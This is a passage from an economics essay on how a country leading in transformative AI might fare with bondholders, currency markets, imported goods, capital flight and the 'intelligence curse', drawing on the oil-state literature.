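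In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. American yields have risen a great deal since then, but war, inflation and deficits explain much of the increase.

If investors come to expect explosive growth, the leader may be most exposed to bondholders just before that growth begins. Suppose investors start charging 8% interest three years beforehand, while GDP is still growing at 4%. If the government refinances a quarter of its old debt each year, its debt rises from 120% to about 125% of GDP over those years, and its annual interest bill rises from about 4% to more than 7% of GDP. Lenders could then demand spending cuts from a government that expects to be far richer within the decade.

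Competition for a share of the future wealth could make this worse. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect to control more AI labour if they are richer when the technology is invented. In the main scenarios, this raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16% before the invention, compared with about 3% without the competition.

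Once the boom begins, old fixed-rate debt helps the government. If growth jumps to 15% and the interest rate on new borrowing to 17% on the same day, but the government refinances only a quarter of its old debt each year, its debt ratio falls from 120% to about 103% in five years. A government that had locked in low rates for decades would do better still. A leader with short-term debt, like the United States, would benefit less.

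### Currency

Faster growth would probably attract foreign money to the leader. Foreigners have already bought American shares because of AI, and they would want more if American companies were extending their lead. The leader's currency would rise, imports would become cheaper, and it would face even less pressure from the foreign exchange market than it does now.

This would make money easy for the leader to obtain but increase its reliance on other countries' goods. If foreigners bring in an extra 3% of its GDP each year and its own citizens invest no more abroad, its imports minus its exports must rise by 3% of GDP. A stronger currency also makes it harder for domestic factories to compete with foreign ones.

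The government might not share fully in the privilege. Investors excited about AI would rather buy shares than Treasuries, as foreign official investors have recently done. Treasury yields could therefore rise while the dollar was strong.

A currency crisis would also be less likely if the leader came to dominate the world economy, because the danger in Gourinchas and Rey's model comes from the leading country's shrinking share of world output. A country with 70% of world output could more easily bear the losses from insuring other countries, and savers looking for a large market in safe assets would have few alternatives.

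However, investors also have to consider how the leader might treat them once it no longer needs their money. A government repays foreigners partly because it wants to borrow again. If it expected never to need foreign money again, it would lose less by taxing foreign shareholders heavily, restricting their withdrawals or defaulting on bonds. Foreigners who foresaw this might sell early, while the government still needed their money. The leader could reassure them with strong courts and a record of respecting foreign property, but those commitments would limit its freedom to ignore foreign investors.

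### Goods

Robots could most easily replace foreign labour. Many countries import clothes, furniture and electronics because workers elsewhere assemble them more cheaply, and that advantage would disappear if a robot cost the same everywhere. Robots could also make it worthwhile to mine lower-grade domestic mineral deposits and to run refineries that are unprofitable at American wages. Once the leader could make its own cheap solar panels, it would need less imported fuel.

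Specialized knowledge is harder to replace than labour. Without ASML's help, a state would have to rediscover decades of detailed engineering before it could make similar chipmaking machines. AI might shorten that work considerably, but the first machine would still need testing, and each failure would mean making new parts. In the meantime, ASML would have bargaining power because it could sell to a competitor whose AI was only slightly behind.

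Construction time is another limit. When choosing parameters for his model, Sytsma found that a chip factory takes between 2.5 and 6.5 years to build and a data centre between 1.25 and 5.5. Suppose a state has a two-year stockpile of an essential material and needs five years to build its own refinery. A supplier that cuts the state off can stop production for three years. If AI and robots halved the construction time, the gap would shrink to six months, and a slightly larger stockpile would close it.

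How soon robots could do this at scale depends on how quickly they could build more robots. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion and once guessed that, soon after AI matched people at most tasks, robotic industry would double in about a year. At that rate, a state that began with $1 trillion of such industry would need nearly nine years to exceed today's world total, or nearly nine months if the industry doubled every month. Davidson originally thought such speed unlikely but later found it more plausible, because better software might greatly improve AI before the industrial expansion began.

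A state could gain freedom by replacing only the few imports that a rival might cut off, while still buying goods like coffee and cars abroad. But it would have to identify those imports correctly. American manufacturers knew they used magnets, yet they were unprepared when China restricted magnet exports.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine what could happen if many states became self-sufficient. Robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, and governments choose home production even where trade would be more efficient. Each state comes to see the others as expendable, diplomacy through trade loses its force, and they prepare for war. This is one of several scenarios in the report that illustrate how AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone. It offers no evidence that trade would decline, but it shows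 why self-sufficiency might be dangerous even if no single state dominated.

### Capital flight

Owners of AI companies could sell their shares and move the proceeds abroad, but the companies' data centres, power stations and robot factories would stay and keep running, even if their value changed. The more of a country's income comes from such equipment, the less its government loses when frightened owners leave.

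Models are easier to move than the machines that run them. A trained model is a set of files that someone could copy to another country in hours, although using it widely would take many chips. Companies could also transfer patents and profits to subsidiaries in low-tax countries, as technology firms already do. An AI leader would therefore find it harder to keep the profits in the country than the machines.

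A determined government could close many of these routes. It could ban the export of models, require companies to keep their most advanced work at home, or take over the companies themselves. Russia's 2022 capital controls kept a good deal of private money in the country, and a government with capable AI could monitor transfers far more closely. If AI did most of the research, the government would lose less if scientists moved abroad.

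Investors who could not withdraw their money would later invest less, and foreigners would bring in less, so the government might have to pay for the next generation of data centres itself. A state that already had enough AI income could afford this, but one still building its lead could not easily replace the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors supply each year.

A government that depended on a few companies instead of many investors might also face pressure from owners who had no need to leave. If those companies provided most tax revenue and ran the military's AI, their threat to delay a project could worry a president more than a fall in the currency. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely, but surprisingly plausible if the company monopolized the best AI and quickly built robots that could make more robots.

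### Taxpayers and the intelligence curse

Governments also depend on their own people for money. Most American federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, so the government needs people to work and comply. If owners of AI and robots received half of GDP and the federal government took 40% of that, it would collect 20% of GDP from them, more than it now raises from everyone. It could then pay for a war without raising taxes on voters, which Johnson feared to do, or borrowing, as Bush did.

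Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the wider problem the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series of the same name. They compare it to the resource curse in oil-dependent states. A ruler whose money comes from oil has little reason to educate people, build a broad economy or bargain over taxes. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies would lose their reasons to invest in people once AI did the work, and that ordinary people would lose much of their power to make demands.

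Some evidence supports the comparison. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that states more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. This seemed to be partly because their governments taxed less and spent more on keeping people content.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing oil states with other states mixes the effect of oil with older differences between them, so they followed individual countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross later replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies.

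Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and it remained one. An established democracy that leads in AI might also remain one, especially as it would already have voting rights, courts and a wide range of other industries. AI income would also go first to private companies, whereas many oil states own their wells. If Andersen and Ross are right, it would matter a great deal whether the state took over those companies.

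AI could also be worse than oil in another way. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides when a government loses support. AI and robots might do these jobs too. Citizens of an oil state can also stop work outside the oil industry, but a strike achieves little if machines can replace the strikers.

The loss of bargaining power would be gradual and could be reversed early on. While the leader still needs human workers, voters could demand shares in AI companies or a legal right to part of the companies' income. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who propose smaller payments meet strong opposition. A similar AI dividend would give people money and a reason to watch how the state managed its AI wealth, but they would still depend on elections and courts to protect the payments.
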